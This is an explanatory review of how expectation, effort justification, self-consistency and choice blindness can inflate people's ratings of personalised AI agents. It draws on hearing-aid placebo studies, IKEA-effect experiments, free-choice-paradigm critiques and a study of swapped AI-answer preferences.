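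The long fitting did not improve the ratings. Scores on the main questionnaire, which covers benefit, satisfaction and quality of life, were about the same after both fittings (p = 0.79), and so were scores on two other questionnaires. At the end, 14 people preferred the hearing aids from the long fitting, 8 preferred those from the short one, and 8 had no preference. A split of 14 to 8 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.286). But with so few people, the true share favouring the long fitting among those with a preference could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 83%, so the result doesn't rule out a fairly strong preference for it.

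This experiment might have missed an expectation effect for several reasons. The same audiologist did both fittings, and other tests made every visit long, so participants may hardly have noticed the extra time. The settings were also weaker than the usual target, which may have made it harder to believe in anybody's expertise. Finally, both fittings used the participant's own hearing test, so Wu and colleagues compared more personalisation with less, whereas a study of agents usually compares some with none.

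One hearing-aid study overstates its result when it concludes that 73% of participants experienced a placebo effect because 22 of 30 preferred one of two identical devices. People who are asked which hearing aids were better after wearing them for six weeks will often name one, whatever they were told about the fitting, because they had a better week or encountered less noise during one of the trials. To show that the fittings caused the preferences, researchers would need to find fewer preferences in a group that had the same fitting twice.

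Wu and colleagues also found that agreeable and younger people were more likely to state a preference. Agreeable people may be more open to suggestion, or they may just be more willing to give a researcher an answer. The researchers searched all combinations of seven predictors in 30 people, and the result for age was barely significant, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

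### How sorting by preference creates a gap

The effect sizes of 0.3 to 0.68 SD come from comparing the preferred device with the other one, not the interactive fitting with the diagnostic one. That comparison produces a gap even when what participants were told about the fitting has no effect, so the effect sizes don't measure the effect of being told.

Imagine four people rate two identical hearing aids. They give the first 5, 6, 4 and 7, and the second 6, 5, 5 and 6, so both average 5.5. Suppose each person prefers the one they happened to rate higher. The preferred hearing aids scored 6, 6, 5 and 7, an average of 6, and the others scored 5, 5, 4 and 6, an average of 5. Sorting the ratings by preference has produced a one-point gap between two identical devices.

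The size of this gap depends on *test-retest reliability*, the correlation between two ratings that the same people give to the same thing. If it is *r*, and ratings have an SD of 1, the difference between a person's two ratings has an SD of √(2(1 − *r*)). When such differences follow a bell curve around zero, their average size, ignoring the sign, is about 0.8 times their SD. So

expected gap from chance = 0.8 × √(2(1 − *r*))

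With a reliability of 0.8, which is respectable for a questionnaire, the SD of the differences is √0.4, or 0.63, and the expected gap is 0.8 × 0.63 = 0.5 SD. This is in the middle of the range Naylor and colleagues found.

Their questionnaires may have been more reliable than that. *Evaluation of the International Outcome Inventory for Hearing Aids* reports a test-retest reliability of 0.94 among American veterans for one of the questionnaires they used. At that reliability, the expected gap is 0.28 SD, and subtracting it would leave between almost nothing and 0.4 SD that could be due to the story. But trials in different fortnights involve different conversations and noise levels, so ratings of the same device probably agree less across trials than in an ordinary retest.

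The calculation also assumes that everybody prefers the device they rated higher. If only three in four people do, regardless of how far apart their ratings are, the gap halves, to 0.25 SD at a reliability of 0.8. In practice, people are less likely to prefer the device they rated lower when the ratings are far apart, so the gap would be somewhat larger than that. Depending on these assumptions, chance could explain all of the reported effect or less than half of it.

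Of the 16 first-time users in the experiment by Naylor and colleagues, 13 preferred whichever hearing aids they wore second. In Vestergaard (2006), *Self-report outcome in new hearing-aid users*, some ratings rose over 13 weeks among new users who wore their hearing aids for more than four hours a day, although the amplification stayed the same. If new users like any hearing aid better once they are used to wearing one, they will both prefer the second one and rate it higher. Varying the order of the fittings prevents this effect from favouring either fitting, but the effect would still widen the gap in ratings between preferred and non-preferred devices. The same could happen with first-time users of personal agents.

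In *Can in-situ self-reports prevent narrative effects?*, Wu, Dorfler and Stangl (2023) analysed the Iowa data both by fitting and by preference. Scores did not differ significantly between the long and short fittings (p = 0.256), but they did between the preferred and non-preferred fittings among the 22 people with a preference (p = 0.003). The presentation attributes the second result to a "narrative effect at the study level", meaning that people join a study of two treatments expecting them to differ. It also calls the result robust because it is almost identical to the one from 2015. But any study that sorts its ratings by preference will tend to find a gap, so a gap produced by chance would replicate just as well. If 22 people always preferred the hearing aid they had rated higher, random variation in the ratings alone would typically give a p-value far below 0.001.

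These researchers wanted to find out whether expectation acts mainly through memory. People who fill in a questionnaire at the end of a trial have to recall several weeks, and they may fill the gaps with what they believe about the device. So the participants also completed 1,235 short phone surveys, several a day, each about the previous three hours. The results showed the same pattern, with no difference between the fittings (p = 0.316) and a clear difference between preferred and non-preferred ones (p < 0.001). The researchers concluded in their presentation that frequent surveys don't prevent the effect. But the fitting story had no measurable effect on either type of report, so the experiment can't show whether one is less susceptible to it.

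There is still a case for the original interpretation. Some people may trust a fitting in which they have a say, while others trust an expert who doesn't ask for their opinion. The story would then shift the two groups' ratings in opposite directions, the average difference between the fittings would be zero, and the effect would appear only when participants were sorted by preference. Researchers could test this by asking participants which fitting they trust more *before* they wear anything, and sorting the ratings by that answer. Luck during the trials can't influence that earlier answer, so any gap would have to come from participants' beliefs. Without such a test, the hearing-aid experiments show that people often prefer one of two identical devices and give convincing reasons for it, but not that a more personal fitting raises ratings.

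### Comparing one label with the other

Experiments that compare ratings under different labels don't have the sorting problem. In Dawes, Powell and Munro (2011), *The placebo effect and the influence of participant expectation*, 20 experienced users tried two hearing aids in a single session. Both had the same settings, for a typical age-related hearing loss, but one was called "new" and the other "conventional". The "new" one scored 9.12 for sound quality and the "conventional" one 8.35, a difference of about 0.7 SD. Fifteen people preferred the "new" hearing aid, and the other five had no preference.

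In the invented study, 0.7 SD would be 0.84 points, or nearly the whole gap. But an estimate from 20 people is imprecise, and some of them may have been polite about technology that the researchers seemed proud of. Politeness would have been less likely to affect the listening test, in which people identified 62.3% of words with the "new" hearing aid and 60.7% with the other. That difference is less than 0.2 SD and could be due to chance (two-tailed p = 0.06). The label affected people's opinions of the sound much more than their ability to identify words.

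Labels can also affect people's judgments outside the laboratory. Wu and colleagues describe a 2003 field trial by Bentler and colleagues in which people reported better results in daily life with hearing aids called "digital" than with "conventional" ones, by about 0.4 SD. All the hearing aids were digital, though only some participants wore identical ones. This makes it hard to argue that the Iowa experiment found no effect simply because expectations wear off over three weeks of use. A more likely reason is that a long fitting suggests a better product less directly than the words "new" and "digital" do.

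None of these labels indicates whose preferences shaped the device. *The role of expectations and patient involvement on sound preference* (2017), a conference poster from the University of Alberta, comes closer to testing this. Sixty people with normal hearing spent an average of two and a half minutes adjusting a distorted recording until they liked it. The researchers then had them compare their own setting with itself, telling them that one version was somebody else's. The 29 people who thought the other setting came from a fellow participant favoured the one they believed was their own by 0.45 SD (p = 0.021). The 31 who thought it came from an audiologist favoured their own by 0.19 SD, which could be chance (p = 0.30).

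The researchers suggest that respect for an expert may cancel out the preference for one's own setting, but the difference between the two groups is small enough that it could be chance. The first group is more relevant here because its task closely resembles comparing one's own agent with a stranger's when both are labelled. Identical sounds produced a gap of almost half an SD, so researchers who use a stranger's agent as a control and tell participants which one it is could mistake the effect of the label for the effect of fit. However, the participants had made the setting themselves, so they may have been defending their work as well as hearing what they expected to hear.

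### AI that does nothing

Several experiments have tested how expectations about AI affect people by describing a system falsely or giving them one that doesn't work. Most predate the current generation of language models. The word-puzzle study by Kosch and colleagues, which used a sham adaptive AI, is still the closest to a study of personal agents, but its participants rated their own performance rather than how well the system matched them.

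Telling people in the instructions that personalisation is experimental is unlikely to remove their expectation that it will help. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2024) tested a stronger warning in *"AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same"*. People had to tell letters apart on a screen while a non-existent AI supposedly adapted the display, and the researchers told some of them that it would make their performance worse. They still expected to do well. Whichever description they had read, people did slightly better with the sham AI switched on than without it, apparently because they took in more information before answering. A second experiment confirmed that the negative description hardly changed what people expected.

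Descriptions have more influence on what people think of a chatbot's character. Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, had people talk to the same mental-health chatbot after reading that it was caring, was manipulative or had no motives. People who came to see it as caring also found it more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. This comparison has a weakness similar to the one in the hearing-aid studies, because it groups people by what they ended up believing, and a good conversation might have led someone to believe that the chatbot cared. Comparing people by the description they were randomly given avoids this problem.

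When researchers ask participants in a blind study to guess which language model was personalised to them, people who liked a model may guess that it was theirs. A high rating for that model therefore doesn't show that the guess raised the rating.

A system can also seem personal because people helped set it up. Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *The Illusion of Control*, gave people settings for adjusting a social media feed, some of which worked while others had random effects. People were more satisfied with the feed when they had settings, whether or not these worked. When the feed didn't match what they had asked for, they often blamed themselves. Someone who writes a specification for an agent has likewise used a control whose effects they can't easily check. If an answer isn't what they wanted, they may decide that they should have explained themselves better and still give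 the agent a good rating.

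## Effort justification: valuing what one has worked on

The participants in Alberta who preferred their own sound setting had spent a few minutes making it. People who help to build a personal agent can spend an hour or more answering questions, comparing outputs or correcting mistakes, and they may like the agent partly because of that effort. This could inflate their ratings even if the researcher says nothing to raise their expectations.

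### From a severe initiation to a long questionnaire

Aronson and Mills (1959), in *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group*, invited women students to join a group that discussed sex. Before joining, some had to read obscene words and explicit passages aloud to a male experimenter, some read much tamer words, and some had no initiation. All of them then listened to the same recording of a discussion, which the researchers had made as dull as they could, so differences in the women's ratings could not reflect differences in the discussion itself. The women who had gone through the embarrassing initiation rated the discussion and its participants more highly than the others did.

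Aronson and Mills explained the result with *cognitive dissonance*, a theory that the psychologist Leon Festinger had published two years earlier. Festinger proposed that people feel uncomfortable when two of their thoughts conflict, and that they try to relieve the discomfort by changing one of them. The thought "I embarrassed myself to get into this group" conflicts with "this group is boring". People can't undo the embarrassment, but they can resolve the conflict by deciding that the group is interesting.

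A participant who spends an hour describing their preferences and then receives a mediocre agent has a similar conflict. They could resolve it by finding merits in the agent or by reminding themselves that the researchers paid them for the hour. Early dissonance experiments varied payment because a large reward gives people a sufficient explanation for what they did. If effort justification works the same way, ratings should be less inflated in studies that pay well than among people who set up an agent at home without pay.

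### A replication in 39 laboratories

In the most common test of dissonance, researchers ask people to write an essay that contradicts their own opinion, then check whether the opinion has moved. The task involves no hard work. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated this test with 4,898 students in 19 countries. Most laboratories told students that their university was considering a large rise in tuition fees. One group wrote arguments for the rise after an experimenter reminded them they were free to refuse. Another group was told to write such arguments, and the remaining students wrote about other policies. In the usual version of the theory, people who chose freely can't blame anyone else for what they wrote, so their opinions should move the most.

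Free choice made no difference. On a scale from 1 to 9, students who could refuse rated the fee rise at 2.60 afterwards, and students who followed instructions rated it at 2.66, a difference of −0.03 SD (confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04). Earlier meta-analyses had estimated the effect at 0.5 or 0.8 SD, and the experiment on which Vaidis and colleagues based theirs had found 2.4 SD with ten people in each group.

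Students who freely argued for the rise did end up 0.26 SD more favourable to it than those who wrote about other policies. Dissonance might explain this, but so might self-persuasion, since people who spend five minutes thinking of reasons for something may find a few of them convincing. Students who argued against their own view did feel more uncomfortable and conflicted, as dissonance theory requires. But within the free-choice group, those who felt worst about it ended up less favourable to the rise.

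Some critics replied that the students without a choice had still felt fairly free, rating their freedom to decline at 4.44 out of 9, so both groups may have experienced dissonance. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, accept that this is possible, but they found nine earlier studies that researchers had interpreted as support for the theory even though the low-choice group had felt freer still.

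The replication did not test effort justification, and Sleegers and colleagues stress that it did not disprove dissonance theory. People could value what they have worked for even if dissonance isn't the reason. But doubt about dissonance as the mechanism makes predictions that depend on it, such as the one about payment, less certain. The result is also a reason to be cautious about small experiments, since most of the earlier essay studies had fewer than 30 people per condition, as do most studies of things people make themselves.

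### Boxes, paper cranes and Lego

Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2011), in *The IKEA effect*, named the best-known version of effort justification after the furniture company whose customers assemble their own purchases. In their first experiment, 52 students either assembled a plain black IKEA storage box or inspected one that was already assembled, then stated the most they would pay for it. The researchers drew a random price, and students who had bid at least that much bought the box at that price. Students did best by bidding what the box was worth to them, because a higher bid could only make them overpay.

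Builders bid $0.78 on average and non-builders $0.48, a difference of about 0.6 SD. Builders also liked the box more, rating it 3.81 on a 7-point scale against 2.50, a difference of about 1 SD. Fit can't explain either difference, because the boxes were all the same. In the invented study of personal agents, 1 SD is 1.2 points, which is more than the whole gap of 0.9.

Participants risked their own money, but the amounts were so small that some may have paid an extra 30 cents just to please the researcher. De Quidt and colleagues also found that real stakes did little to reduce demand effects in most of their tasks. However, each student saw only one version of the box, so the researchers' comparison was not obvious.

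In the next experiment, people who had folded an origami frog or crane bid 23 cents for it, while other people bid 5 cents for the same pieces and 27 cents for pieces folded by experts. To test whether the folders were bidding out of sentiment or expected others to value their work too, Norton and colleagues asked 14 more students to bid on their own crane and guess what the average student would bid. They bid 19 cents and guessed 21. The sample is small, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the folders thought their cranes were good. Participants who misjudge their own agent in this way would sincerely rate it highly and expect a stranger to agree.

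The third product was a small Lego set of 10 to 12 pieces. Students worked in pairs, and each bid on both their own set and their partner's, which allowed a comparison within each person. Some received a set already built, some built theirs, and some built it and then took it apart.

| What the student did | Bid on own set | Bid on partner's set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received it built | $0.32 | $0.26 | $0.06 |
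| Built it | $0.84 | $0.42 | $0.42 |
| Built it and took it apart | $0.43 | $0.29 | $0.14 |

Builders bid more on both sets, perhaps because building had made them more enthusiastic about Lego. Subtracting the bid on the partner's set removes that general enthusiasm, just as subtracting the rating of a second agent removes general politeness. The difference was 42 cents for builders and 6 cents for students who were only given a set, so being assigned a set added little by itself.

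Students who took their set apart had spent more time on it and handled it more than anyone else, yet they valued it only slightly above their partner's. Norton and colleagues conclude that labour increases liking only if it ends in success. In their last experiment, with 39 students, those who finished an IKEA box bid $1.46 for it, and those who had to stop two steps before the end bid $0.59.

A simpler explanation for part of this is that a heap of bricks or an unfinished box is worth less to anybody. Norton and colleagues reply that the students had all the pieces and could have finished the job quickly. But no group received a half-built box from somebody else, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the 87 cents came from the lost sense of achievement and how much from the missing steps.

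Sarstedt, Neubert and Barth (2017), in *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication*, repeated the comparison with loom bands, which are bracelets woven from small rubber rings. They divided 103 students in Germany among five groups. One group chose a ready-made bracelet from three designs and wrote an essay about it, while another spent about 20 minutes making one from a kit. The essay writers bid €0.29 on average and the makers bid €1.65, according to Barth (2019), who reports the bids in full in *Selected Contributions to Psychological Ownership Research in Consumer Behavior*. The difference is more than 1.5 SD, though with only 19 people in each group the true effect could be much smaller. Writing an essay also takes effort, so to raise bids the effort apparently had to go into making the bracelet, not just into another task in the same session.

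In the other three groups, students made a bracelet after hearing that a start-up might produce the best designs. Those who finished bid €2.06. Taking the bracelet apart lowered the bid to €0.66, but stopping halfway lowered it only to €1.53, a drop that could be due to chance. The evidence that leaving the task unfinished lowers bids is therefore weaker than the evidence that destroying the result does.

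Sarstedt and colleagues also asked students how strongly they felt that the bracelet was "theirs", though they didn't legally own it yet. Students who had made the bracelet felt this much more strongly, and the feeling statistically accounted for part of their higher bids, whereas pride accounted for none. An earlier study by Norton's team had suggested pride as the explanation, but the two teams measured it differently. The disagreement matters for personal agents because people can feel ownership without doing much work. If that feeling raises the rating, a participant might get it from naming the agent or seeing the words "your agent", and a shorter questionnaire would not remove it.

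### A better fit or a product of one's own

Unlike an assembled box, a personal agent depends on what its user asked for, so users may value their own agent more because it suits them better. The same is true of customised goods. Franke, Schreier and Kaiser (2010), in *The "I Designed It Myself" Effect in Mass Customization*, studied products that customers design for themselves, such as T-shirts, watches and phone covers. Customers will pay more for their own designs, and better fit is one likely reason. To test whether it was the only one, Franke and colleagues compared self-designed products with products designed by other people, accounting for how well each matched the buyer's preferences. People still valued their own designs more, and the extra value was linked to a feeling of accomplishment.

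Suppose someone would pay €16 for a T-shirt they designed and €10 for one that a stranger designed to the stranger's own taste. The €6 difference reflects both how well the shirt suits them and the fact that they designed it. Now suppose they would pay €13 for a shirt that someone else designed but that suits them just as well as their own. Fit then accounts for €3 of the difference, and having designed the shirt accounts for the other €3.

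Studies of personal agents rarely include an equivalent of the €13 shirt. When participants know which agent is theirs, comparing it with a stranger's agent is like comparing the €16 shirt with the €10 one, because the stranger's agent suits them less and they also had no part in making it. To isolate fit, researchers need either an agent that suits participants equally well but that they did not work on, or a way to keep participants from knowing which agent came from their work.

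Asking participants how well each agent suits them is not a reliable way to find equally good matches, because their answers are also the outcome. If pride in their work raises participants' ratings of their own agents, then a participant's own agent and another agent that both score 6 are not equally good matches, and the comparison hides the inflation it was meant to reveal. The method can work reasonably well with T-shirts, where the outcome is a price and fit is measured separately.

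Norton and colleagues point out that people show T-shirts and watches to others, so some of the value of having designed them may come from showing them off. Few people show off a chatbot's instructions, so that part of the effect may be smaller for agents, although plain storage boxes also produced an effect.

### Robots and chatbots that people set up themselves

Robots that people assemble are a closer comparison to personal agents. Tsumura and Yamada (2023), in *Can IKEA effect promote empathy for agents?*, describe an experiment by Sun and Sundar in which people who set up a robot themselves evaluated it more positively. Feelings of ownership and accomplishment contributed to this, but the perceived burden of the process lowered evaluations, so a tedious setup could cancel the benefit.

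Tsumura and Yamada had 40 people in Tokyo spend about 45 minutes building a dog-shaped Lego robot. Before and after, participants answered 12 questions about empathy, such as whether they would want to protect the robot if others took advantage of it. Scores rose from 34.9 to 38.4 on a scale from 12 to 60, or about 0.4 SD. Empathy for the other person in the room did not change, so participants weren't just giving higher answers to everything the second time. But everyone built a robot, and no comparison group spent the 45 minutes watching or playing with a finished one, so the rise could come from familiarity or from seeing the robot move at the end.

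Customising a chatbot usually changes what it does, so it is hard to tell whether users value it more out of pride in their work or because it has improved. Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *I wanted it to feel more personal*, asked 169 people who had given a chatbot lasting instructions or built their own version of one open-ended questions about it. Many described the chatbot as something they had made, and several were proud of it. One compared the experience to watching their children succeed. Others felt a duty to keep using or refining the chatbot because they had put work into it. But one user said it was the same system "beneath whatever shell I created".

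These comments sound like the IKEA effect. But about 79% of the users also said that customising had made the chatbot more supportive, mostly in practical tasks, and they may well have been right. About 70% had kept revising their instructions after the first version. The respondents had also chosen to customise, and the sample may be missing people who tried it and saw no benefit.

In *Not Just Novelty*, Long, Gero and Chilton (2024) followed 12 scientists and engineers who used an AI tool in ten sessions over three weeks to write opening posts about technical topics. Once users were familiar with the tool, after about four sessions, they rated it 12.1% more useful than before and felt more ownership. The increase came mainly from a feature that let them edit the tool's prompts. The tool also adapted to users without any effort from them, by adding their earlier posts to the prompts as examples,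 but this brought no significant benefit. Effort justification could explain this pattern, but the edited prompts may also have simply worked better than the added examples.

In an experiment by Song and colleagues, summarised by Skjuve and colleagues, people who had customised an AI felt more ownership of it and were more forgiving when it made a mistake. Forgiveness may affect ratings of alignment more than pride does, because participants who forgive answers that don't suit them leave out evidence that the agent has misunderstood them. Other measures may be less sensitive to customisation. In a study by Wald and colleagues, customising a chatbot had no direct effect on how much people trusted it.

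### When work exposes faults

Working on a system can also make people think less of it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust and Impressions of Model Accuracy* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020), participants looked at images in which a simulated AI system had tried to detect objects. Those who gave the system feedback trusted it less and thought it less accurate than those who didn't, even when its accuracy improved in response.

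This contradicts a simple rule that more work means a higher rating, probably because of where the work directs people's attention. People correcting a detector have to look for its errors, and they may remember those errors when asked how accurate it is. People folding a paper crane focus on the next fold, and they end up with a finished crane. A detector that still makes mistakes after many corrections is more like a box that people aren't allowed to finish, though this comparison fits less well for participants whose detector improved.

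How generous participants can be also depends on the question. Anyone can check accuracy in detecting objects, so there is little room for generosity in rating it. Whether someone likes a storage box is entirely up to them. "How well does this agent match your preferences?" falls between the two, because participants can compare an answer with what they would have wanted, but nobody else can tell them they are wrong.

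Work should therefore raise ratings most when participants write down their preferences, don't see the failed attempts, and then receive a finished agent. It should raise them less, or even lower them, when participants spend the session marking bad outputs. Correcting an agent could have either effect, depending on whether participants can see that the corrections worked. Fell's participants grew confident in the energy agents they had corrected. By contrast, one user in Skjuve and colleagues' study had tried without success to get a chatbot to stop flattering them, and could list exactly what was still wrong with it.

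### Does a longer elicitation raise the rating?

In preference learning, effort justification predicts that if two groups receive agents that behave identically and suit them equally well, the group that answered questions for an hour should give higher ratings than the group that answered for ten minutes. An ordinary study can't test this, because an hour of answers also contains more information and should produce a better agent. Researchers would have to discard the hour-long group's extra answers and build every agent from ten minutes' worth.

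The prediction assumes that liking keeps growing with effort. If people value an agent because they feel it is theirs, ratings should jump once they have made a recognisable contribution and then level off. Several results fit this second pattern better. Tsumura and Yamada cite work by Marsh and colleagues in which five- and six-year-olds overvalued things they had made, but not more so when they had put in more effort. In Tsumura and Yamada's own study, half the participants built a robot alone and half shared one with a partner. Empathy rose about as much in the pairs (4.0 points) as among the solo builders (3.2 points), though with 20 people in each condition, a moderate difference could have gone undetected. The people in Alberta favoured their own setting after doing far less work than building a robot.

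Some evidence suggests that the amount of work also matters. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring IKEA effect in self-expressive mass customization*, identify the extent of choice as a key cause of the effect in customised products, and self-expression as the reason for it. But more choice usually allows a better fit and requires more work, as does a longer list of questions about someone's preferences.

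The closest test is the hearing-aid experiment by Wu and colleagues in Iowa, in which the longer fitting did not improve the ratings. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because the audiologist did much of the work and there were only 30 participants. None of the experiments described here varied how long people spent stating their preferences while keeping the AI agent the same.

If effort raises people's ratings, comparisons between training methods are the most exposed to this bias. Participants would rate an agent more highly when its training method needed 200 judgements from each of them than when it needed ten, even if both methods had produced the same agent. Ellis and Huang avoided this problem by scoring their models on held-out choices instead of asking people how satisfied they were.

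## Self-consistency: standing by preferences already stated

Telling a researcher "I like blunt answers" can affect how a participant rates a blunt agent an hour later. They may approve of its bluntness because they asked for it and don't want to contradict themselves. Or they may have had no view on bluntness until they were asked, formed one in order to answer, and kept it. The agent then matches what they want, but only because the study helped create that preference. If they would have rated the same agent lower without being asked, their rating is inflated by the difference.

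Hiding which agent was trained on whose preferences gives only partial protection against this effect. Participants who asked for bluntness can recognise it without a label, and a preference they formed during the study will still lead them to favour the blunt agent. Comparing that agent with a generic one doesn't cancel the effect either, because the generic agent doesn't do what they asked for.

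Dissonance theory would explain this by the discomfort people feel when they reject something they requested. Another explanation, *self-perception*, requires no discomfort. As *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* describes it, people may learn what they like the same way they learn what others like, by observing behaviour and then finding reasons for it. Someone who remembers asking for blunt answers may conclude that they like them.

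### The free-choice experiment

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm published an experiment that seemed to show people changing their preferences to fit a choice. In this *free-choice experiment*, participants rate or rank a set of items, choose between two that they placed close together, and then rate or rank everything again. The chosen item usually goes up and the rejected one goes down. Researchers call the combined movement the *spread*. For about fifty years, they took a positive spread as evidence that choosing changes preferences.

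Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, objected that a spread can appear even when nobody's preferences have changed, because ratings contain errors and a choice reveals something about people's preferences that the ratings missed.

Suppose 100 people rate two chatbot answers. Each person's real liking is 7 for one answer and 5 for the other, but their first ratings are slightly off, and they all give both answers a 6. They then choose between the two. People also make mistakes when choosing, so only 75 pick the answer they like more. When they all rate both answers again, the errors cancel out and the ratings average 7 and 5.

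For the 75, the chosen answer rose by one point and the rejected one fell by one point. For the 25, the opposite happened. So

average spread = 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−2) = 1

The experiment produced a one-point gap even though everyone's liking stayed at 7 and 5 throughout. The hearing-aid researchers produced a gap in much the same way, by sorting their ratings according to which device people preferred.

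Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated experiments in which true preferences never changed. Hard choices between equally rated items still produced a spread in ratings, while easy choices between a liked and a disliked item produced almost none. Dissonance theory predicts the same pattern, because an easy choice needs little justification. A larger spread after hard choices therefore doesn't show which explanation is right.

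To separate the two, Chen and Risen changed when people chose. They had 80 students rank 15 art prints twice and choose between the prints they had first ranked 7th and 9th. Half the students chose between the two rankings, and their spread averaged 2.20 places. The other half chose only after the second ranking, yet their spread was already 1.75 places. A choice can't affect a ranking that came before it, so most of the usual effect seems to be an artefact.

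These students made 12 choices and expected to receive only one of the prints they picked, which may have left them little to justify. In a second experiment, 100 students knew they would get whichever print they chose. The spread was 1.94 places when they chose after the first ranking and before the second, and 0.94 when they chose after both. The difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06), but it suggests that choosing may have had a real effect as well.

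Chen and Risen also gave a mathematical proof of their objection. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed that the proof fails in general, although its result holds in a special case. Chen and Risen's experiments don't depend on the proof, since they measured a spread among students who had not yet chosen.

### How large the real effect is

Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled 43 studies with 2,191 participants, all using designs that avoid the artefact. Choosing changed preferences by 0.40 SD on average (confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). Izuma and Murayama had earlier estimated 0.26 SD from four such studies, compared with 0.61 SD in a meta-analysis of the traditional design. The artefact had exaggerated the effect, but choosing something still seems to make people like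 it more.

The true figure could be lower than 0.40, although Enisman and colleagues found no sign of publication bias. The studies they analyzed averaged only about 50 participants each, and meta-analyses had also supported the essay experiments before the replication in 39 laboratories.

It also doesn't convert directly into rating points, because the SD in these experiments is usually that of the spread, which combines four ratings. In the invented study, single ratings have an SD of 1.2 points. If their test-retest reliability is 0.8 and their errors are independent, the SD of the spread is 1.2 × √(4 × 0.2), or about 1.07 points. An effect of 0.40 SD would then be 0.43 points, nearly half of the 0.9-point gap.

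These experiments are only a rough guide to agent studies, because their participants chose between two similar items and then rated those same items. Writing a page of preferences is a bigger commitment than picking a poster, which could make the effect larger. But participants in an agent study rate answers they have never seen, which relate only indirectly to what they wrote, and this could make the effect smaller.

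Researchers could measure the effect by varying when people write down their preferences. All participants would rate the same set of agents, some blunt and some gentle, but half would state their preferences before rating and half afterwards. If people who asked for bluntness beforehand rate the blunt agents higher than people who asked for it afterwards, stating the preference probably raised the rating. Trying the agents first could also influence what people ask for, so researchers would need to check that both groups ask for similar things.

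### Defending a choice one didn't make

People sometimes defend a preference they never stated. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues showed people pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face and asked why the participant had chosen it. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that people missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment. Some people gave reasons that were true only of the face they had rejected. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

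Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, tested whether a swap affects later choices. Forty people chose between faces, with three swaps each, and then chose again from the same pairs. They picked the same face 93.3% of the time when there had been no swap, but only 56.6% of the time after a swap. At the end they rated every face separately on a 10-point scale. They rated the face they had originally chosen 1.2 points higher than the other when there had been no swap, and 0.2 points higher after a swap.

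Chen and Risen's objection doesn't apply to this result, because the experimenter decided at random which choices to swap. Johansson and colleagues also report that people stuck to their original choice only 43.8% of the time after swaps they had missed. Unlike the 56.6%, which includes everyone, that figure covers only missed swaps. It probably overstates the effect, since people with weak preferences are both more likely to miss a swap and more likely to change their minds.

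People who receive the wrong face also look at it for longer, which might make them like it more. In a second experiment, some participants looked at the rejected face for ten seconds while knowing they had rejected it. They stuck to their original choice 78.3% of the time, compared with about 62% for people who believed they had chosen the rejected face. So the belief had its own effect, though longer viewing may also have contributed.

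Izuma and Murayama describe an experiment by Sharot and colleagues in which people believed they were choosing between two holiday destinations shown too briefly to read. The screen had shown only nonsense. People later gave a higher rating to the destination they thought they had chosen, but their ratings did not change when a computer made the choice. If the same happens with personal agents, people could come to prefer an agent because they believe it follows from their choices, even if the researcher mixed up the files and it does not.

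### Accepting a stranger's specification as one's own

Choosing between faces is quite unlike writing down one's preferences, but a survey in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) comes closer. In it, 160 people in a park rated how strongly they agreed with 12 moral statements, including one about whether governments should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime. A hidden paper slip then came off the questionnaire, which reversed the meaning of two statements but left the ratings unchanged. Participants read these two statements aloud and explained their views.

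Participants noticed or later corrected 47% of the reversals made to their ratings, and 69% accepted at least one. Even people with strong opinions missed some. The accepted reversals had moved ratings by an average of 4.4 points on a 9-point scale, and 31% of reversals to ratings at the very ends of the scale went unnoticed. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered people's answers to a political survey during a Swedish election campaign, and participants detected no more than 22% of the changes.

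It is less clear whether accepting a reversed opinion changes the original one. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) found lasting changes in two experiments. But *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, a study in Argentina, found no change in voting intentions. Its participants were less confident about swapped answers, even when they didn't report a swap. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, most people could still reproduce their original rating after seeing a false one, whether or not they had noticed the change.

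Wu (2026), who was not part of the hearing-aid team, tested in *Aligning to Illusions* whether people notice when their stated preferences are swapped, using the kind of data that researchers use to train language models. Fifty people recruited online compared pairs of AI answers. In four of each person's 20 comparisons, the next page showed the answer they had rejected under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked them to explain their choice. They pointed out only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people pointed out none. One person who had picked a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star then praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet.

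The figure of 91% undetected probably overstates how often people failed to notice a swap. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant said explicitly that they had not selected that answer, so complaining about its quality didn't count. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine who had never objected described them in a questionnaire afterwards. The participants may also have cared little about many of the pairs. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

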